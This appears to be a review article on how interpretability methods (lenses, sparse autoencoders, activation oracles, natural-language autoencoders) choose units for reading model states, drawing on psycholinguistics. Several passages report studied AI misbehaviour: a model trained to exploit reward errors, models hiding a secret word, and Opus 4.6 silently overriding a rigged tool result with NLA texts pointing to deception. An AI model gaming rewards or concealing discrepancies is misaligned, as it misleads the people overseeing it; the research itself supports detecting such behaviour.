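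### Is "Einstein" a stored whole?

Choosing between one "Einstein" feature and several parts looks like choosing between storing "sadness" whole and assembling it from "sad" and "-ness". Similarly, "gave" may be stored as one form that also carries the past tense, much as absorption makes the "short" feature carry information about the first letter.

The comparison with psycholinguistics fails because the dictionary of features is the researcher's description of the model. Psycholinguists ask what a reader's memory contains, which doesn't depend on the statistical method used to study it. A researcher can describe the same model state with one "Einstein" feature or several broader ones, so finding an "Einstein" feature is no evidence that the model stores Einstein as a unit. Showing that it does requires experiments on the model itself, such as reversing the "Obama" neuron and checking which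 facts the model can still recall.

The parts also differ. "Sad" and "-ness" are pieces of a word that come in a fixed order, whereas "scientist" and "German" are properties of a person that the SAE simply adds together.

### Other kinds of dictionary

If no dictionary is canonical, researchers need another way to judge dictionaries. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* proposes five criteria: each feature should represent one concept, no two features should represent the same concept, every concept should have a feature, no feature should go unused, and few features should be active at once. Across hundreds of SAEs, the features that contributed most to the total activation tended to be harder to interpret and more often duplicated other features. Averages that count every feature equally hide this problem. But the criteria can't settle the choice of unit, because applying them requires first deciding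 whether "Einstein" counts as one concept or several.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) assigns each state to one vector from a fixed codebook, rather than to a sum of features, after merging the tokens of split words. In RoBERTa, an older model, removing the chosen vector's direction reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy by 93%, to 6%. Guessing between positive and negative would give about 50%, so the removal mostly reversed the classifier's answers. On three tasks in Llama-2-7b, the reductions were only 13%, 6% and 2%, and ordinary clustering produced larger ones. Using one vector per state is also restrictive, because describing "cardinals" as both birds and plural would require a codebook entry for that combination.

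Some concepts may not be single directions or points. In GPT-2, for example, the states for the days of the week form a circle. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) groups states into clusters that can have curved shapes. In the median case, only about 45% of tokens belonged to any cluster, and the share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in later ones. The paper used the clusters only to compare layers and models, so it is unclear how well such units would work for readouts or interventions.

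### Asking a model to read its own state

The earliest free-text methods required no training. Patchscopes (2024) copies a state from one prompt into another that asks about it. To find out what colour a model associates with a word, a researcher can take three steps:

1. Run the model on "Here is a purple broccoli" and save the state at "broccoli".
2. Run it on "The color of x is green or purple?" and replace the state at "x" with the saved one.
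3. Let the model finish its answer.

SelfIE, also from 2024, similarly inserts a state into a prompt and asks the model to interpret it. Kaplan and colleagues used much the same method when they tested whether a model could repeat a word from a single vector.

When a model describes its own internal state, its prior expectations also affect the answer. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that models often answered "green" for purple broccoli. Across four models, answers were 12% to 28% less faithful for objects with a strongly expected colour than for other objects. Some of this gap could come from the state itself, if the model encodes an unlikely colour less strongly.

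Their remedy compares the patched prompt with one that simply contains the word "broccoli":

adjusted score = (1 + α) × patched score − α × unpatched score

Suppose "green" scores 4 and "purple" scores 3 in the patched prompt, while the unpatched scores are 5 and 1. With α = 1, the adjusted scores are 3 for "green" and 5 for "purple". This correction improved faithfulness by up to 33% in relative terms. However, the correct answer in these tests was always the less expected one. A state that had merely lost the information "broccoli" might score 3 for both colours, and the correction would still favour "purple". Tests with ordinary green broccoli would show whether the correction creates new errors.

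### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study and add each state v to the vector h of a placeholder token:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

The last factor gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept states from different layers. Training used about a million examples. The oracle had to answer questions about a model's hidden instructions, classify texts and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the states it received. Training took 10 hours for Qwen3-8B on one H100 graphics processor.

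Karvonen and colleagues then tested oracles on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. It could also identify from the difference between two models' states that one had learned to give risky financial advice, a finding that takes a phrase to express. But they warn that oracles often give incorrect guesses, and they did not train the oracles to express uncertainty.

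A correct answer may also reveal less about the model than it seems to. In an experiment from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), one model reconstructed the input text from a state and another answered questions using only that text. Together they matched Patchscopes on half of its tasks. An oracle could also answer by reconstructing the input text, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) says makes oracles hard to evaluate.

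Karvonen and colleagues addressed the problem by teaching models facts about invented people and then prompting them with only a name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions about these people correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training. The oracles must have obtained a little information that wasn't in the prompt.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on questions about short texts. Each method was given only the state at the last token. With Llama-3.1-8B, Patchscopes scored 0.027 out of 1, SelfIE 0.120 and an activation oracle 0.423. The paper's own method, which reconstructs the text and then has a separate model answer from the reconstruction, scored 0.608. Readers can inspect the reconstruction to tell whether an error arose before or during the answer. But in 28% of the reconstructions, at least half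 of the four-word sequences were repeats. The scores also measure only how well each method recovers the input, so they don't show whether it can find an unstated intermediate concept.

### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer V turns a state h into a short text, and the reconstructor R turns the text back into a state. Training minimises

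loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

The two copies first learn from summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because without this step the texts are nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for writing texts that allow accurate reconstruction, which raises the share of variance explained from 0.3–0.4 to 0.6–0.8.

Free text can express how concepts are related, which a list of words can't. In the blackmail scenario, one description of Claude Opus 4.6's state read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In another experiment, an AI agent investigated a model that had secretly learned to exploit known errors in its reward system. SAE features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, while NLA texts connected these habits to the reward errors. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same altered model, so the connection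 may have come from the verbalizer's own weights.

An NLA also lets researchers intervene on a model by editing a description. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a system that rewarded even numbers led the model to give more odd numbers. This result is more informative than the rhyme result, because adding a vector that encodes "mouse" might simply make that word more likely.

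### Identifying a state without describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) object that an accurate reconstruction doesn't make a description true. If the verbalizer mentioned the same king whenever a text concerned a certain dynasty, the reconstructor could learn to treat his name as a code for the dynasty. The reconstruction would then be accurate even if the text never mentioned the king.

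Results from a similar system, which Chalnev developed independently, support this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the system's texts identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. However, simple linear probes classified the same states better.

False details, or confabulations, are common. For a passage about Korean historical records, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. They found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

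*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness one claim at a time. Claims about the input are the easiest to judge because anyone can compare them with the text. Claims about what the model suspects or intends matter most for safety, but there is no similar reference to check them against.

Outside evidence sometimes helps in interpreting free text. When an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to the English message about vodka, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA texts suggesting that the model had identified the user as Russian. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies in the original language.

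*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that rewarding true claims about the input and penalising false ones near the end of training reduced false claims in NLA descriptions. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague. The paper also reports that Qwen3-8B could judge a writer's native language or a book's period better from NLA descriptions than from the original text. The descriptions must therefore do more than repeat the input, although the verbalizer may have learned to draw some of these inferences itself.

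Longer training made descriptions better for reconstructing a state, but didn't always make them better for understanding it. All the evaluations improved over the first 100 steps. Reconstruction kept improving after that, but the descriptions later became less useful for identifying a book's period or a method of calculation.

### Choosing between lenses, features and text

| Method | Cost | What it can express | Connection to the state | Interventions |
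|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-lens | One matrix multiplication per layer | Single tokens | Calculates a score for each token | Swap or remove a token's vector |
| SAE | Training for each dictionary, then cheap readings | Labels of any length for learned features | Calculates activations, but people or models guess the labels | Change or remove a feature |
| Activation oracle | 10 GPU-hours of training for an 8B model, then one generated answer per question | Answers to chosen questions | Learned, with no built-in check | None built in |
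| NLA | Nearly 600 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for a 27B model, then about 500 tokens per state | Descriptions without a question | Reconstruction tests the whole text | Edit the text and rebuild the state |

For a claim about one concept, such as "black hole", Concept Lens has an advantage over an NLA because it gives each phrase its own score, as Gong and colleagues point out. An NLA's reconstruction error applies to the whole description.

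The compute a method needs also affects which units a researcher can find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of readings by averaging the states of neighbouring tokens. Averaging made a secret word harder to recover, because the word was clearest at the start of a reply. But it made invented information easier to detect, as long as the averaged stretch was no longer than the invented passage. A unit can therefore extend over many tokens, and a method that reads one position at a time may not suit it.

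Text and features can also work together. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. NLA texts suggested it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph built from SAE features supported this, because a feature for "ends in 91" was already active when the model read the question and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA texts also referred to deception at the token where the model gave its answer, but the graph tested only the explanation of the arithmetic.

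## How should a unit be chosen and tested?

A researcher choosing between tokens, words, phrases and learned features could start from what psychologists know about how people read. People seem to recognise many complex words through their morphemes, and they also remember something about many whole words. If language models resembled human readers closely enough, these findings would narrow the choice before anyone ran an experiment on a model.

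### Does the human evidence transfer?

Readers and models face a similar trade-off between storing whole words and assembling them from parts. Lehtonen, Varjokallio and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical models of morphology predict eye-tracking measures during visual word recognition*, note that a Finnish noun has about 150 inflected forms, so storing them all would take a lot of memory. But Finnish readers take longer over inflected nouns than over comparable simple ones, so assembling words takes time. Hakala (2018) suggests that the best solution may therefore be to store some words and assemble others. Training might lead a model to a similar mixture, because its weights and layers are limited. Frequency also matters for both. People recognise common words faster, and GPT-J was more confident in derived nouns that appeared often in its training data.

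However, models and human readers get their units differently. A tokenizer, fixed before training starts, can split "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling", and the model has to reassemble the word. Readers never have to do this, so evidence that a model rebuilds words doesn't show that it reads as people do.

Similar behaviour can also have different causes. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) compared three small models with people who guessed the missing words of about 3,000 sentences. The final predictions of GPT-2 and Pythia correlated at 0.92. The researchers then applied the logit lens to a second set of texts and counted how many of the top ten tokens at each layer were English words. The share was fairly high at most layers of GPT-2, but in Pythia it started very low and levelled off only around layer 10 of 13.

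Part of this contrast may come from the logit lens. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the lens can make some sense of its early layers. Pythia uses two separate matrices, which Buxó-Lugo and colleagues give as the likely reason for its low start. Their experiment is therefore evidence that two models can agree in their outputs but differ in their readouts, and weaker evidence that they compute in different units.

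*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reviews evidence that as models get better at predicting the next word, their probabilities fit human reading times less well. Simple counts of words and word pairs then account for more of the gap between predicted and actual reading times.

The methods of psycholinguistics therefore transfer to language models more safely than its findings. The finding that "corner" primes CORN in people is not evidence about Llama. But comparing "corner" with "brothel", which overlaps with "broth" in the same way but has no suffix, would be just as useful in an experiment on Llama as it was with people.

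### Choosing units by description length

Another method that transfers is to propose several complete inventories of units and see which one predicts the data best. This requires a way to generate inventories. Morfessor, a program that Finnish researchers developed, does so by looking for the shortest description of a text. The description has two parts, a lexicon that spells out each unit and the text itself, written as a series of pointers to the lexicon:

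cost = length of lexicon + α × length of text in pointers

Long units make the lexicon longer but the text shorter. The number α sets how much the text counts.

Suppose a text contains only "walk", "jump" and "help", each with no ending and with "-s", "-ed" and "-ing". That gives 12 word forms. Suppose also that each letter in the lexicon costs 5 bits. A lexicon of 12 whole words needs pointers of about 3.6 bits, while a lexicon of three stems and three endings needs only about 2.6 bits per pointer but often uses two pointers for a word. With α = 1, this simplified version of the calculation gives:

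| Cost in bits | Whole words | Stems and endings |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicon | 330 | 90 |
| Text, each form 10 times | 430 | 543 |
| Total | 760 | 633 |
| Text, each form 100 times | 4,302 | 5,428 |
| Total | 4,632 | 5,518 |

Splitting gives the lower total for the short text and storing whole words gives the lower total for the long one, because the saving on each occurrence eventually outweighs the larger lexicon. The same reasoning favours storing common words whole and splitting rare ones. Lowering α to 0.1 for the long text would give splitting the lower total again.

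Like byte-pair encoding, Morfessor uses no information about meaning, but it leaves a word whole only if doing so shortens the description. The designer still has to choose α, an arbitrary number like the count of merges in byte-pair encoding, but researchers can test different values against human data.

### Which inventories predict human reading?

Such tests usually rely on surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is:

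surprisal = −log₂ P(word)

A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. If an inventory splits a word into parts, the word's surprisal is the sum of the parts' surprisals. Researchers fit a statistical model to people's response times with and without surprisal, then measure how much including it improves the fit.

*Using Statistical Models of Morphology in the Search for Optimal Units* (Virpioja, Lehtonen and colleagues, 2017) compares units of different sizes for Finnish nouns. With α = 0.01, Morfessor split the 360 test words into 3.1 units each on average, close to a linguist's division. With α = 0.8 it produced 1.7 units per word, and with α = 10 it left the words whole. The best prediction came from combining the α = 0.8 inventory with a whole-word model. That inventory left most derived words whole, along with two-thirds of the nouns that had a single inflectional ending.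 Virpioja and colleagues take these results as support for dual-route models.

Lehtonen and colleagues recorded eye movements over the same 360 words to separate early stages of reading from late ones. In one experiment, people judged single words. In another, they read rows of seven unrelated words and only occasionally had to say whether a row contained a made-up word. The table shows how much each inventory improved predictions of the first fixation on a word and of the remaining time spent on it.

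| Units | Single words: first fixation | Single words: remaining time | Rows: first fixation | Rows: remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 19 | 145 | 0.5 | 66 |
| Linguists' morphemes | 61 | 132 | 40 | 122 |
| Morfessor, α = 0.8 | 56 | 194 | 11 | 134 |

Lehtonen and colleagues conclude that readers use morphemes early and a mixture of units later. Whole words did relatively well in the later measure only when people had to judge each word, which suggests that part of the whole-word advantage comes from checking the answer.

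The evidence for the early stage is weaker than it appears in the table. First fixations were shorter on longer words, probably because readers planned to look again. They were also shorter on words with a high morpheme surprisal, although greater difficulty should make fixations longer. The statistical model didn't control for word length, so the morpheme inventory may have predicted first fixations mainly because words with more morphemes are longer. The single-word experiment also doesn't independently support α = 0.8, since its response times were part of the data that Virpioja and colleagues had analysed.

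The best inventory depended on word length, even within one language and one task. In the row experiment, whole words best predicted total first-pass reading time for nouns of up to eight letters, while α = 0.8 was clearly best for longer ones.

Oseki, Yang and Marantz (2019), in *Modeling Hierarchical Syntactic Structures in Morphological Processing*, asked whether a model needs morphemes to predict how fast people recognise English words with two morphemes, such as "teacher" and "unlock". A model of letter sequences improved the fit by 3.5, just short of significance. A model of syllables improved it by 12.8, and three models with morphemes improved it by 13.7 to 14.6. The best of the three also gave each word a tree structure.

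Oseki and colleagues present this as evidence against theories without morphemes. The comparison with letters supports their claim, but syllables did almost as well as morphemes, and many English affixes are syllables. They did not test Baayen and colleagues' learning network, which maps letters directly to meanings. Oseki and colleagues concede that words with only two morphemes are not enough to distinguish a tree from a simple sequence.

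### When the units are tokens

Nair and Resnik's token-based model did well overall but worse on split words. They also looked at how surprisal changes with the number of pieces in a word. If each piece takes effort, words with more pieces should have higher surprisal. Surprisal did rise with the number of morphemes. With byte-pair tokens, it jumped between unsplit words and words in two pieces, then stayed about the same for three and four. The token count mostly separates common words from rare ones.

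Nair and Resnik's 2023 paper used two sources of reading times, and one of them, the Natural Stories Corpus, had an error. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues report that the original release of the corpus, which more than 120 papers cite, paired reading times with the wrong word, one position away. The corpus's maintainers announced this in 2025, so Nair and Resnik presumably used the faulty version. Their statistical model included the three preceding words, which may have hidden the error. The other source, eye movements of people reading newspaper articles, gave similar overall results.

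Adding up token surprisals is still common, for example in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026), a study of Chinese. For many models, the simple sum isn't quite the surprisal of the word. Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, explain that GPT models and many others mark where a word begins but not where it ends. The probability of the token "black" therefore includes texts that continue with "mail". The correct formula is

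P(word) = P(its tokens) × P(new word starts after them) / P(new word starts before them)

Suppose the token "black" has a probability of 0.02, a new word follows it half the time, and there was an 80% chance that the previous word had ended. The word "black" then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.0125. When Pimentel and Meister corrected two earlier analyses this way, the measurements changed significantly but the conclusions did not.

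Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that researchers should choose their units first and then convert the model's token probabilities into probabilities for those units. Their method adds up the probabilities of all the token sequences that correspond to a given series of units. It can follow rules that depend on context, such as treating a comma as a separate unit in "end, he" but not in "1,000". Some strings can be divided in more than one way. For example, one Chinese sentence can mean that a ping-pong ball auction is over or that the ping-pong bats have sold out, depending on where the reader puts the word boundaries.

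Kiegeland and colleagues tested tokens, characters and two kinds of word using the eye movements of 46 people. Surprisal improved predictions of total reading time for tokens and words but not for characters. They warn against ranking the kinds of unit by these improvements, because each kind divides the reading times differently and needs its own controls for length and frequency. The Finnish study and Oseki and colleagues avoided this problem by adding up the surprisal of a word's parts and always predicting the response to the whole word. Researchers who compare readout vocabularies likewise need to test them all on predicting the same outcome, such as the model's answer to a question.

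Kiegeland and colleagues call tokenization an implementation detail, though they accept tokens as a natural unit for research on the model. Their description is reasonable for research on readers, who never see the tokens, but less so for research on the model. Converting output probabilities into words reveals nothing about the units inside the model, since the same conversion works whether the model computes in fragments or in whole words.

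### Four tests for a unit inside a model

The easiest test is to re-split the text. If a model treats "blackmail" as a unit, the representation at the word's last token should stay much the same when a researcher splits the word at different points. Canonicity measures this for words that have a single token. A stable representation is good evidence that the model treats the word as a unit, because the model has reached the same state from different pieces. A changed representation is weaker evidence against this, since the model may only have processed an unfamiliar split incorrectly.

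The second test asks whether the frequency of the whole matters beyond that of its parts. Oseki and colleagues provide a template, because they put whole-word frequency and the summed surprisal of the morphemes into the same statistical model and found that both mattered. For a language model, the outcome could be how accurately it answers questions about a word's meaning. The probability of the second token would be a poor outcome, because for a word of two tokens

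log count(whole) = log count(first token) + log P(second token | first token)

If an analysis already includes the first token's count, the whole word's count adds only information about how predictable the second token is given the first. As with people, a frequency effect wouldn't prove that the model stores the word. Finding no effect across a wide range of frequencies would be more informative, because it would be evidence against word-specific storage.

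Frequency counts should come from the model's own training text where that is public. Where it isn't, estimating frequency from the model itself could help. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (Hopton, Re and colleagues, 2026) estimates frequency this way, which changed how much different measures contributed to predicting reading times.

The third test compares swapping a whole concept with swapping its parts. Researchers replace the vector for one concept with the vector for another, then do the same with the vectors for the concepts' individual tokens, keeping the total size of the change the same. If the whole concept is the unit, swapping the concept vectors should change the model's answer more reliably than swapping the token vectors, and it should change the answers to several questions.

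Finally, the result should hold under another tokenizer. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *The Impact of Token Granularity on the Predictive Power*, show how to test this. They trained models on the same Wikipedia text with 11 vocabularies, from 256 tokens to 128,000, and compared how well the models predicted reading times. A vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, far smaller than GPT-2's roughly 50,000, gave the best predictions. But on sentences that mislead readers about their grammar, models with larger vocabularies generally gave the critical words lower probabilities.

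They also ran the models before any training. Even then, a vocabulary of 4,000 tokens improved the fit to reading times by about 2,550, compared with 1,900 for 128,000 tokens. An untrained model hasn't been fitted to any English text, so this difference comes from the way the tokenizer cuts long and rare words into more pieces. Researchers who claim that a trained model uses a certain unit should therefore check that an untrained model with the same tokenizer doesn't give the same result.

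### A worked example with "blackmail"

Suppose a model reads about someone who threatens to reveal a secret unless he is paid, and a lens returns "black". The tokenizer splits "blackmail" into "black" and "mail". No published experiment has settled whether the model has one representation of blackmail, but the following protocol could.

1. Write down the alternatives. The model might use one unit for blackmail, combine separate representations of "black" and "mail", use a broader unit for coercion, or merely be preparing to write the token "black".
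2. Collect passages that describe blackmail without using the word. Add matched passages about robbery, kidnapping and bribery, and others about black paint and the postal service. Set half of each group aside for the final tests.
3. Average the model's states over the blackmail passages and subtract the average for the matched crimes. Then remove whatever lies along the lens vectors for "black" and "mail". The remainder is the proposed blackmail direction. This step is strict, because a real blackmail unit may overlap with "black" simply by making that token likely.
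4. Present the word itself in several splits, such as "bl" + "ackmail" and single letters, and in translation, such as the French "chantage". Check whether the state at the last token points in the proposed direction each time.
5. Remove the direction while the model answers questions about the passages set aside, such as what the person who pays hopes to get. Remove the vectors for "black" and "mail" in a separate run, and random directions of equal size in a third.

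The four alternatives predict different results in the last step:

| What the model uses | Removing the blackmail direction | Removing "black" and "mail" |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for blackmail | Harms answers about blackmail only | Does little harm to these answers |
| Two separate parts | Does little harm | Harms answers about blackmail, paint and post |
| A unit for coercion | Also harms answers about robbery and kidnapping | Does little harm to these answers |
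| A plan to write "black" | Does little harm | Makes the word less likely but leaves the answers intact |

The researcher can then swap the blackmail direction for one built the same way from the bribery passages. If the swap works, the model should now answer that the payer wants a favour rather than silence, and its answers about who proposed the payment and who has something to hide should change to match. Swapping the vectors of the two words' separate tokens should change these answers much less.

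The frequency test needs a few hundred similar words, from common ones such as "blackmail" to rare ones, because a single word can't show an effect of frequency. For the tokenizer test, the researcher would repeat the protocol on a model whose tokenizer encodes "blackmail" as one token, ideally a model that is otherwise identical.

If removal and swapping work but unusual splits fail, the model probably has the unit but can't always activate it when the word is split in unfamiliar ways. If the word passes in every split but removal changes nothing, the state contains information about blackmail that these answers don't depend on. The researcher should add "blackmail" to the readout vocabulary, as a unit the model uses, only if the interventions succeed. A last check is whether "blackmail" then outranks "black", "mail" and "extortion" on new passages about blackmail and ranks low on other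 passages.

### Matching the unit to the question

Even a unit that passes every test suits some questions better than others. The table gives reasonable starting points.

| Research question | Unit to start with | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Why does the model miscopy a string? | Token | Split the same string differently |
| What does it recall about a person or place? | Whole name, read at its last token | Swap the name and ask for several facts |
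| How does it inflect a new word? | Morpheme or grammatical feature | Include look-alikes such as "corner" |
| Which unstated step led to an answer? | Words and phrases | Swap the concept across several questions |
| Does it suspect a test or have a hidden plan? | Free text | Test the description with an intervention |
| What does a state contain that nobody has thought of? | Learned features | Repeat with several dictionary sizes |
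| How long do people take to read a word? | Word, or morpheme if its structure matters | Use correct word probabilities and control for length |

Researchers can need different units for the same stretch of text, depending on what they are studying. For "cardinals", a researcher studying copying needs the two tokens, one studying verb agreement needs the plural feature, and one studying the topic of the text needs the whole word in its context.

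When the research question doesn't settle which units to use, running the same analysis with two inventories takes little extra work once the model's states are saved. A monitoring team could read the same transcripts with single tokens and with a list that includes phrases, then compare how many known cases of misconduct each one catches at the same rate of false alarms. If the longer list catches no more, the team can keep using single tokens for that purpose, since they take less work. If it catches more, the team can use the extra cases to choose which phrases to test first with the blackmail protocol.
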